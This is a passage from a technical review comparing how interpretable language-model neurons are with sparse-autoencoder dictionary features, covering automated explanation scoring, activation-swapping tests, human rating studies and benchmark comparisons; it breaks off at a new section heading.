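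Another test used a linear classifier fitted to the activations of groups of neurons with similar explanations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16, but 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69. A classifier can apparently detect many concepts from almost any small group of neurons, and the explanations helped little in choosing the group.

### Swapping activations between prompts

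A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model uses it by swapping activations between prompts, a method called an interchange intervention. Suppose a model correctly completes sentences like "The year after 2023 is". Researchers record a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then substitute it for the neuron's activation on the 2023 sentence. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

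The researchers did this for neurons whose explanations concerned numbers, verbs, times or locations, which together make up 27% of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. In each task they ranked the neurons by explanation score and swapped the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them.

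Huang and colleagues found that swapping neurons chosen by their explanations changed the model's answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones. Only the number neurons did better than random. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept on the test prompts did much better in every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons. The study found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

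These results are stronger evidence against the explanations than against neurons, since choosing neurons by their actual activations worked. The failure of single neurons is also less surprising given that naming the next year depends on which year the model was given. A neuron that fired equally on every year would fit the description "years" perfectly, but it wouldn't distinguish 2000 from 2023, so swapping its activation between the two would change nothing.

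Transluce's later pipeline fixed part of this by describing positive and negative activations separately and choosing among many candidate descriptions. But it kept the five random texts, so the calculation for "2001" still applies. Its scores also don't measure any effect a neuron has on the model's output.

### What triggers a neuron and what it promotes

A neuron can fire on one thing and promote another in the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that fires on phrases about bidding and competition and promotes the word "war". Describing only its inputs or only its output would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war".

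Two methods describe a unit by its effect on the model's output. Vocabulary projection normalises the unit's output vector and multiplies it by the same matrix U that ROTATE uses to get token scores. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The token-change method runs the model on 32 short random prompts, fixes the unit at a high activation, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. Vocabulary projection requires no input text, but unlike token change, it leaves out whatever later layers do with the unit's output.

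Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether each description matched what activated the unit and how the unit affected the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's peak activation per sentence was higher on average for the first five. For the output test, the model under study continued prompts such as "I think that" while the researchers held the unit at several positive and negative values. They did the same with two randomly chosen units. Gemini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

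The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The neurons come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 80 from each layer.

| Description from | Llama MLP neurons | Gemma 2 SAE features, MLP | Llama SAE features, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 85.6 / 36.9 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
| Transluce's pipeline | 89.8 / 39.0 | – | – |
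| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 / 45.8 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| Token change | 74.0 / 43.8 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| All three methods, joined | 84.9 / 44.6 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 |

Transluce's descriptions were the best at predicting what activates a neuron, but they barely beat guessing about its effects. Their pass rate of 39% means that Gemini identified the right texts for about 9% of neurons, assuming it chose at random for the rest. The equivalent figure for vocabulary projection is about 19%. Describing a neuron's output therefore helps, but most neurons still can't be recognised from their effects.

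The test itself may explain some of the neurons' poor results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and half of the texts came from pushing the neuron in the negative direction, which a description of its positive side would not cover. A single neuron may also have too little effect to give 25 tokens of text a recognisable theme. SAE features from MLP layers also did poorly, while those from the residual stream did well, so a unit's location in the model seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a neuron.

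The neurons' high pass rates on the input test also need careful interpretation. An SAE feature is usually at exactly zero, and if it is zero on all ten sentences, its description fails. Neurons are almost never at exactly zero, so even an irrelevant description passes about half the time. The test is also much easier than Huang and colleagues' because a description that is far too broad can pass if one or two of its five sentences happen to strongly activate the neuron or feature.

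A search through a fixed dataset can entirely miss what a unit responds to, which bears on the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Some SAE features look dead because nothing in a reference dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of a sample of dead residual-stream features and 9% of dead MLP features, using prompts built from output-side descriptions and tokens.

Tests of this kind remain uncommon. A 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists eleven studies that score descriptions by simulation and three that check them by steering the model.

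### Several descriptions for one neuron

One remedy for a recall of 50% is to give each neuron more than one description. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this by grouping the texts that activate a neuron. Their method, PRISM, takes 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, instead of only the few strongest. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating texts.

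OpenAI listed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score (AUC) is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance. Across 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron averaged 0.85, while OpenAI's single descriptions averaged 0.64.

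This comparison is unfair because PRISM's 0.85 is the average score of the best of five descriptions for each neuron. The average across all five was 0.65, practically the same as OpenAI's. Kopf and colleagues also gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of these still averaged 0.65. Choosing the best of five therefore accounts for a good part of the 0.85, but the remaining gap of 0.20 shows that at least one of PRISM's descriptions usually captures something real about the neuron.

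The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best description of each neuron scored 0.71 on average, but the mean across all descriptions was 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance. The five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often about as dissimilar as five descriptions picked at random. That could mean that Llama's neurons are very polysemantic, but with a mean score near chance, it could equally mean that most of the descriptions are wrong.

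The test averages a neuron's activation over a whole text of up to 512 tokens, so strong activation on a single word barely changes the average. This bias may partly explain why SAE features, which are active on few tokens, scored even lower than neurons. PRISM is also slow, at about nine minutes per neuron. Describing all of Llama's neurons would take one GPU almost eight years.

NeuronScope, the system by Liu and colleagues, splits explanations into separate conditions and rewrites them. It clusters the conditions by their wording, whereas PRISM clusters the texts that activate the neuron. NeuronScope's clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, so it may count one idea as several meanings if GPT-4o phrases it in several ways.

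The rewriting step generates eight candidate descriptions in each of up to five rounds and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. It raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 over the same system before rewriting. However, up to 40 extra attempts should raise a score even if GPT-4o learned nothing from the earlier results. Extra sampling also raised scores for Choi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with 40 independent attempts, and they compared it with Transluce's method only through examples.

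A list of a neuron's meanings is more useful for some purposes than for others. An accurate list is clearly better than a description of one item on it for predicting when the neuron will fire. When the neuron does fire, the list only narrows down what the model has detected, as with A and C in the two-neuron layer, and other neurons are needed to tell which one it was. A list can also warn someone who plans to switch the neuron off about what else might change.

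But a longer list has more chances to match any text, as with ROTATE's merged descriptions. A fair test must therefore penalise wrong items as well as missing ones. Huang and colleagues' two measures would work here if precision were calculated for each item and recall for the whole list. PRISM's best-of-five score shows only that one item is right.

Knowing how much each meaning matters would also help. Some methods for image models describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared these weighted lists with single concepts, using a vision model to judge which concepts were present in each image. In one image network, using an average of 4.4 concepts instead of one raised the correlation with the neurons' activations from 0.18 to 0.29. In another, using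 about two concepts instead of one raised it from 0.27 to 0.32. Even the weighted lists left most of the variation in activations unexplained.

### What human raters add

People can check descriptions without relying on a second model's guesses, but many studies have shown raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most. A rater who sees ten pictures of dogs will approve the description "dog" even if the neuron doesn't respond to most other dogs or responds weakly to cats. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al., CVPR 2026) instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across a whole dataset.

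Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description, and most labels would be uninformative because most concepts are rare. So the researchers showed raters more of the images on which the neuron was active and a vision model detected the concept, then weighted each image to correct for this oversampling. This reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

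Rater error was the other obstacle. Crowd workers answered wrongly about 13% of the time, so most "yes" answers for a rare concept would be wrong. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, one rater would correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings with a prior probability using Bayes' rule. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" raises the probability that the concept is present to only about 6%, and three raise it to about 75%.

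The final study tested five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The neurons were MLP units in one network and convolutional channels in the other. For every description, three raters labelled each of 180 images. The best method, which assigns each neuron the single concept that best fits its whole range of activations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments, did not beat simpler methods, although its descriptions had rivalled those of human experts in its developers' tests. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the uneven quality of MAIA's answers and its focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes its descriptions too specific.

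A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in activations. It isn't directly comparable with Transluce's 0.61, because Transluce tested mostly on strongly activating texts, while these results cover the whole dataset. Labels that record only whether a concept is present also can't match graded activations exactly, and the remaining rater errors lower the correlation further. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the correlations, since it stayed much the same when the researchers combined the ratings in other ways.

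There is much less human evidence for language models. Kopf and colleagues had one co-author label the clusters for six units and rate how mixed each unit seemed. The ratings agreed well with PRISM's automatic score, but ratings of six units by one co-author are weak evidence. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who ran three large studies with human participants, note that direct human comparisons of neurons with learned dictionaries are also scarce.

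## Interpretability scores of neurons and dictionary features compared

Descriptions of neurons are often incomplete or wrong, but descriptions of dictionary features also fail, so the case for dictionaries depends on testing neurons and features in the same way. Such comparisons favoured dictionaries by a wide margin in 2023 and 2024, but the margin almost disappeared on a standard benchmark in 2025. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the tests used.

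### The 2023 comparisons

Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer with a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on the neurons' activations. One of the researchers rated a sample of neurons and features without knowing which were which. He interpreted each unit, then scored his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the tokens that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit promoted. The maximum total score was 14.

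Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from all of them, to avoid judging units by their top activations alone. The annotator rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

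Features also scored higher than neurons in automatic tests. Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict activations on new texts, and its predictions were better for features. A language model then used the same descriptions to judge whether a given token was one that the unit strongly promotes or a random one. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This last result is especially persuasive because the SAE learned only from activations, and nothing in its training encouraged features to have explainable effects on the output.

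These figures leave out 460 features (11% of the dictionary) that almost never fired. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction also lost 21% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. The model is also an extreme case because it has only 512 neurons to represent a large and varied collection of text, so each neuron probably responds to far more unrelated things than a neuron in a bigger model does. Size alone may not make neurons easier to interpret, though, since Bills and colleagues found that neurons' scores fell as models grew.

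In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied OpenAI's procedure to Pythia, a family of small open models, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They based each simulation score on only ten text fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored between −0.11 and 0.57, averaging 0.31.

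Their main result compares SAE features from the residual stream with the stream's coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. It doesn't test neurons, although it is often cited as evidence against them. In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The coordinates did no better than random directions, which is unsurprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

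Cunningham and colleagues did test real neurons in the MLP layers, and reported mixed success. Many SAE features scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired. The scoring procedure skipped any unit whose activation varied on fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might fire often enough to be scored. The rule therefore excludes many failed features from a dictionary's average score, but keeps nearly every neuron in the average for neurons.

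In the residual stream, dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. An SAE can therefore produce units that are easier to describe without having more features than dimensions. The smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they covered less of what the model represents.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to predict an activation for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research organisation, tested two cheaper scoring methods. Scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini at the prices of the time would have cost about $125 by either method and $4,700 by simulation.

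For a detection score, a language model reads a description of a unit and a few texts, and says which of the texts activate the unit. For a fuzzing score, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model says whether those tokens activate the unit. For example, the sentence "She visited South Korea" activates the neuron that responds to the names of countries, and even the vague description "text about travel" would lead the model to the right answer in a detection test. In a fuzzing test, the marks might be on "South Korea", which is correct, or on "visited", which is not, and "text about travel" would give the model little help in telling these apart.

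EleutherAI found that in fuzzing, the scoring model mostly failed to reject wrongly marked texts, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. A low fuzzing score can therefore result from a poor scorer as well as a poor description.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used fuzzing and detection scores to compare SAE features with neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them. The standard set-up tested each feature or neuron on 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Ten of the activating texts came from each tenth of the activation distribution. On a sample of 600 SAE features, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

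Paulo and colleagues report that neurons scored only slightly above a randomly initialised, untrained SAE, which scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. They don't give the neurons' own scores. They then made the neurons sparser by keeping only the most active ones on each token. With the top 32 kept, Gemma's neurons scored 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection, well below the 0.76 and 0.74 of the larger of two SAEs. Llama's top-32 neurons scored 0.55 and 0.53, no better than the random SAE, while features of an SAE for the MLP scored 0.79 on both tests.

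These scores are medians, and the distributions hardly overlap. On fuzzing, three quarters of the SAE features for Llama's MLP scored above 0.69, while three quarters of the top-32 neurons scored below 0.62.

The test itself may account for some of the trouble with unmodified neurons. Paulo and colleagues used texts of 32 tokens. Suppose a neuron is above zero on a third of all tokens. The chance that a text never activates it is then

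(2/3)³² ≈ 0.000002

so there are almost no inactive texts for a description to rule out. The top-k rule removes this problem. If only 32 of Llama's 14,336 neurons in a layer are active on each token, the average neuron fires in about 7% of 32-token texts.

### Neurons on an SAE benchmark

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested neurons on SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. They treated each neuron as a dictionary feature, with its activation as the feature's strength and its output weights as the feature's direction. They also tested using only the ten most active neurons on each token, and tested the neurons of a model with random weights. The SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs. The results below are for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

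| Test | SAE | Neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.594 | 1.000 | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Sparse probing | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

For the automatic score, GPT-4o described each unit and then labelled 14 texts as active or inactive, and its accuracy was the score. The top-10 neurons scored within 0.01 of the SAE. Ye and colleagues report an uncertainty of about ±0.27, which is much larger than any difference between the methods. The pattern was similar in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, where the SAE scored 0.782, neurons 0.710, the top-10 neurons 0.772 and a transcoder 0.790.

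But the top-10 neurons account for only 24% of the variance in the MLP output, compared with 59% for the SAE. All the neurons together account for all of the variance, since they make up the layer, but they score lower, at 0.751. An analyst who uses only the neurons that are as describable as SAE features therefore leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained.

Absorption is a known defect of SAEs. Suppose a feature fires on words that begin with S, except for "short", where a separate feature for "short" fires and carries the information about the first letter. Anyone who relies on the S feature will miss that word. The test measures

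absorption = contribution of absorbing features / (contribution of absorbing features + contribution of main features)

where a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by how closely its direction matches that of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the letter. Neurons scored zero, and Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage. But the random model scored almost zero too. A set of units with no clean feature for the letter S has little to absorb, so a low score doesn't show that the units are good.

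In sparse probing, the researchers pick the few units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and train a classifier on those units alone. In Ye and colleagues' figures, the SAE scored slightly higher than neurons in both models, though by only 0.003 in Llama. They nevertheless describe neurons as equal or slightly better. The random model did better than the top-10 neurons.

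SAEs had a clear lead only in the removal of spurious correlations. The test starts with a classifier that has learned to use a misleading clue, for instance one that predicts a person's profession partly from their gender. The researchers set to zero the 20 units that contribute most to the misleading clue and measure how much of the possible improvement results:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

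If the original accuracy is 70% and the best possible is 95%, the SAE's score of 0.219 corresponds to an accuracy of 75.5% and the neurons' 0.048 to 71.2%. We would expect this result under superposition, because a clue spread over hundreds of neurons survives the removal of 20. However, Ye and colleagues warn that the test is unstable, with scores ranging from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units they removed.

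Another test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Edits to neurons and edits to SAE features both left other facts unchanged more than 95% of the time, but an edit that does nothing would also leave them unchanged. Both kinds of edit changed the intended fact less than 1% of the time. On this evidence, neither neurons nor SAE features gave useful control over single facts.

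### A human check of 200 units

Ye and colleagues also took 50 units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and one author read the ten texts that most activated each unit. The author sorted the units by whether their texts showed a superficial pattern (such as a particular word), a conceptual pattern (such as a topic) or no clear pattern.

| | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
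| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Surprisingly, the annotator recognised a pattern in only 15 of 50 SAE features, compared with 14 of 50 neurons. Samples of this size are consistent with a true difference of 15 percentage points in either direction, so the result does not establish that the two rates are equal. The transcoder's 27 of 50 is harder to attribute to chance, although much of its lead consists of superficial features.

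The ratings of unmodified neurons were not truly blind. The annotator was not told where each unit came from, but in a separate guessing task correctly identified 86% of the unmodified neurons from the small and highly variable numbers beside the texts. Accuracy for the other three kinds of unit was 13% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Bricken and colleagues' ratings were very different, with a median of 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Both studies relied on a single annotator from the team. But Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, which should make neurons look worse, while Ye and colleagues showed only the top ten texts. This could explain why neurons did better in the later study, but not why SAE features did worse. The lower SAE scores may have more to do with the larger model, the particular SAE or a stricter annotator.

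### Why the results differ

The table lists comparisons of neurons with dictionary features. In Paulo and colleagues' results, each pair of numbers gives the median fuzzing and detection scores. The random baseline is an untrained SAE in their work and an untrained model in Ye and colleagues'.

| Comparison | Measure | Dictionary features | Neurons | Top-k neurons | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
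| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | Human rating, median | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | Promoted tokens identified | 74% | 58% | – | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia MLP layers | Simulation score | Many higher than neurons, many never active | Lower | – | – |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing / detection | 0.76 / 0.74 | – | 0.62 / 0.59 (k = 32) | 0.55 / 0.54 |
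| Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Fuzzing / detection | 0.79 / 0.79 (MLP) | – | 0.55 / 0.53 (k = 32) | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| Ye and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy on 14 texts | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 (k = 10) | 0.679 |
| Ye and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on 14 texts | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 (k = 10) | 0.656 |
| Ye and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Units with a clear pattern, out of 50 | 15 (SAE), 27 (transcoder) | 14 | 18 (k = 10) | – |

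Both later studies include Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features for the MLP beat top-k neurons by 0.24 on fuzzing and 0.26 on detection, whereas Ye and colleagues found a lead of 0.01.

The SAE's location explains little of this. Ye and colleagues used SAEs for MLP outputs, while Paulo and colleagues tested one for the MLP and one for the residual stream. The residual-stream SAE scored 0.02 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection, but the gap of 0.24 to 0.26 already appears with the MLP SAE. Paulo and colleagues' SAEs for Llama were also about eight times wider, but in Gemma an eightfold difference in width changed scores by only 0.03 to 0.04.

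The value of k also seems to matter little. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, reducing k from 256 to 32 raised the neurons' scores by at most 0.03, and in Llama by at most 0.01. Going from 32 to 10 would have to help far more than that to close the gap. Ye and colleagues gained about 0.06 by going from all neurons to ten, but that gain includes the effect of changing from neurons that are nearly always active to neurons that are nearly always silent.

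An effect of the layer is harder to rule out. Ye and colleagues' figures come from a middle layer, and Paulo and colleagues do not state which layer their neurons came from. Ye and colleagues also found that methods usually differed less from each other than results varied between layers and runs. Still, for the layer to be the explanation, it would have to lower the neurons' scores by about 0.25 and leave the SAE's nearly unchanged.

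The scoring tasks differ more than they first appear to. In both, a language model decides which texts activate a unit. But half of Paulo and colleagues' texts were active, compared with only two of Ye and colleagues' 14. Let h be the share of active texts that the scorer labels correctly and f the share of inactive texts that it wrongly labels as active. Then

detection score = (h + 1 − f) / 2

accuracy on 14 texts = (2h + 12(1 − f)) / 14

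Suppose the descriptions of SAE features correctly identify 90% of active texts (h = 0.9) and wrongly flag 20% of inactive ones (f = 0.2). Suppose the descriptions of neurons are too narrow, with h = 0.4 and f = 0.12. The detection scores are then 0.85 for SAE features and 0.64 for neurons, but the accuracy on 14 texts is 0.81 for both. Missing more than half of the active texts has little effect on the neurons' accuracy because only two of the 14 texts are active.

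These values are invented, but narrow descriptions are a real problem for neurons, whose descriptions had a recall of 50% in Huang and colleagues' test. A test with so few active texts is poorly suited to detecting this problem.

The range of activations probably matters for a similar reason. Half of Paulo and colleagues' activating texts came from the weaker half of the distribution. Ye and colleagues do not say how strongly the unit responded to their two active texts. If these were mostly strong examples, neurons would benefit more than SAE features, since neurons tend to be cleaner at the top of their range. Bricken and colleagues found that even SAE features fitted their interpretations less well at low activations. But the effect on SAE features' scores is small. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, descriptions based only on top examples scored 0.73 on fuzzing, compared with 0.77 for those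 based on the whole range.

The two studies may also have measured neurons at different places in the model. Ye and colleagues measured MLP neurons after the nonlinearity, but Paulo and colleagues do not say where they measured theirs. If their "neurons" were coordinates of the MLP output or the residual stream, we would expect scores close to those of random directions, as Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia. The Llama figures would be consistent with this explanation, though the top-32 neurons in Gemma scored somewhat better than random.

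The balance of active and inactive texts and the range of activations therefore most likely explain why the two results differ, though it is still unclear which neurons Paulo and colleagues used. Scoring the same neurons and SAE features on both tests would settle most of the question. Until then, there is weak evidence from Ye and colleagues that neurons and SAE features are equally easy to describe, and from Paulo and colleagues that neurons are close to random.

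### What random models score

Whether 0.656 is a high score for a model that has learned nothing depends on what counts as chance. In Ye and colleagues' test, picking two of the 14 texts at random would give an average accuracy of 0.755, slightly more than Llama's neurons scored with descriptions. Labelling every text inactive would score 12/14, or 0.857, higher than any of the methods. Accuracy on such an uneven set of texts can at best rank methods, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that a description is 80% right.

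In Llama, the SAE scores 0.161 above the random model, the top-10 neurons 0.151 and all neurons 0.095. In Gemma 2 2B, the leads are 0.103, 0.093 and 0.031 respectively. Neurons look less impressive by this measure, particularly in Gemma. But the random baseline has no top-k rule and no SAE, so it is a proper control only for the unmodified neurons. A random model's top-10 neurons might score higher than its full set, in which case some of the 0.151 would come from sparsity alone.

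An untrained model can produce units that can be described, because it responds differently to different tokens. Each token starts as a random vector, and a neuron with random weights will respond to an arbitrary but fixed set of tokens. If that set includes "file" and "span", a description that lists these words will predict some of the neuron's activations. Bricken and colleagues found something similar when they shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on it. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". They could not make sense of most of the other features, and concluded that training gives a model much more structure than the text alone would.

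Sparse probing has the same weakness. Units from the random version of Llama predicted the properties with 0.837 accuracy, presumably because individual words already reveal a lot about a text's sentiment or topic. High scores on either test therefore show that activations follow some regularity in the text, but not that the model learned that regularity or uses it. This applies to SAE features as much as to neurons. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that SAEs can yield interpretable features even from randomly initialised transformers.

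Random models are less likely to score well on tests of a unit's effects. In Gemma, the random model scored 0.004 on spurious-correlation removal, compared with 0.170 for the SAE. In Llama, the random model scored 0.053, about the same as the real neurons. Llama's neurons therefore have no measurable advantage over an untrained model on this test, which is a more serious problem than the small gap in automatic scores.

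### Neurons trained to be sparse

Ye and colleagues made neurons sparse by discarding activations after training, whereas Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built sparsity into the model. They trained small five-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, and a top-k rule after the ReLU allows only eight to be active on any token, both during and after training.

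GPT-4o-mini used the top activations of 100 randomly chosen neurons to describe them, then classified 20 new texts per neuron as active or inactive. Ten of the texts activated the neuron and were sampled in proportion to activation strength, and the other ten did not activate it, so random guessing and always answering "inactive" both score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Score | 95% interval |
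|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense model | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense model of equal loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense model of equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons scored more than three times as far above chance as those of the dense model that predicts text equally well. Extra width explains little of the difference, since the dense model of equal width scored 0.667. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story.

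Some of the gain may again come from the test, because a neuron that seldom fires is easier to classify as active or silent. The comparison does not include a dense model with a top-eight rule added after training, which would show how much the training itself contributes. Sampling active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron also gives less weight to weak activations, where mixed meanings are most likely to appear.

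The result seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who gave up on sparse training because a neuron that represents several features can give a lower loss than one that represents a single feature. That advantage should be smaller when neurons are plentiful and the text is simple. The Sparse Transformer has eight times as many neurons as the dense model of equal loss, and children's stories contain far fewer topics than the web.

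Across the 35 small models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. If that ratio held for models trained on ordinary web text, a much larger share of neurons could be readable without a dictionary, but the ratio comes from a single five-layer design and a very narrow kind of text.

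## Case studies of neurons with an identified function

Average scores show little about what a particular neuron contributes to a model's predictions, so some researchers have studied small groups of neurons closely. They work out what activates a neuron or which tokens its weights promote, then change its activation and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

### Context neurons and word pairs

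*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched seven Pythia models for neurons that track any of over 100 properties of text, such as being in French. It used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to at most k neurons of a layer. With k = 1, the search finds the neuron whose activation best separates text with the property from text without it.

A single neuron was enough to detect some properties of a text. One neuron fires on nearly every token of French text and on little else, and others do the same for US patents and for code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only if the surrounding code is Go. Researchers tested these context neurons by setting each one to zero on every token and measuring the model's prediction loss. The loss rose on the type of text the neuron responds to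 and hardly changed on other text.

Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large model can probably spread its handling of French over many more of them. A neuron in a large model can be just as selective as one in a small model and still account for much less of the model's behavior.

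A neuron's importance can also change while its meaning stays the same. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) follows a neuron that detects German text through training. The effect of removing it grew from 0.4% at an early checkpoint to over 10% at a later one, as neurons in later layers began to combine its signal with particular sequences of words.

Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons apparently monosemantic, but stress that monosemanticity is extremely hard to prove. A very rare second meaning would probably not appear in a random sample of text. The French neuron also fires on French names within text in other languages, and many code neurons do not fire inside comments.

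The results for word pairs were very different. The researchers probed for 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something else separately. They found many neurons that separated a compound almost perfectly from pairs that share only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. For one neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

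Several mixed neurons can still identify a compound together. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed. The two-neuron layer from the first section identifies C in the same way, because only C activates both neurons. Word pairs that share a neuron interfere with each other, because that neuron's activation alone doesn't show which pair is present, but adding the activations of several neurons distinguishes the right pair. This works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at each token. French text can have many other properties at the same time, and its language matters at every token, which may be why French has its own neuron.

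Probe scores can also make a neuron seem more specific than it is. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen non-titles to lower the score.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

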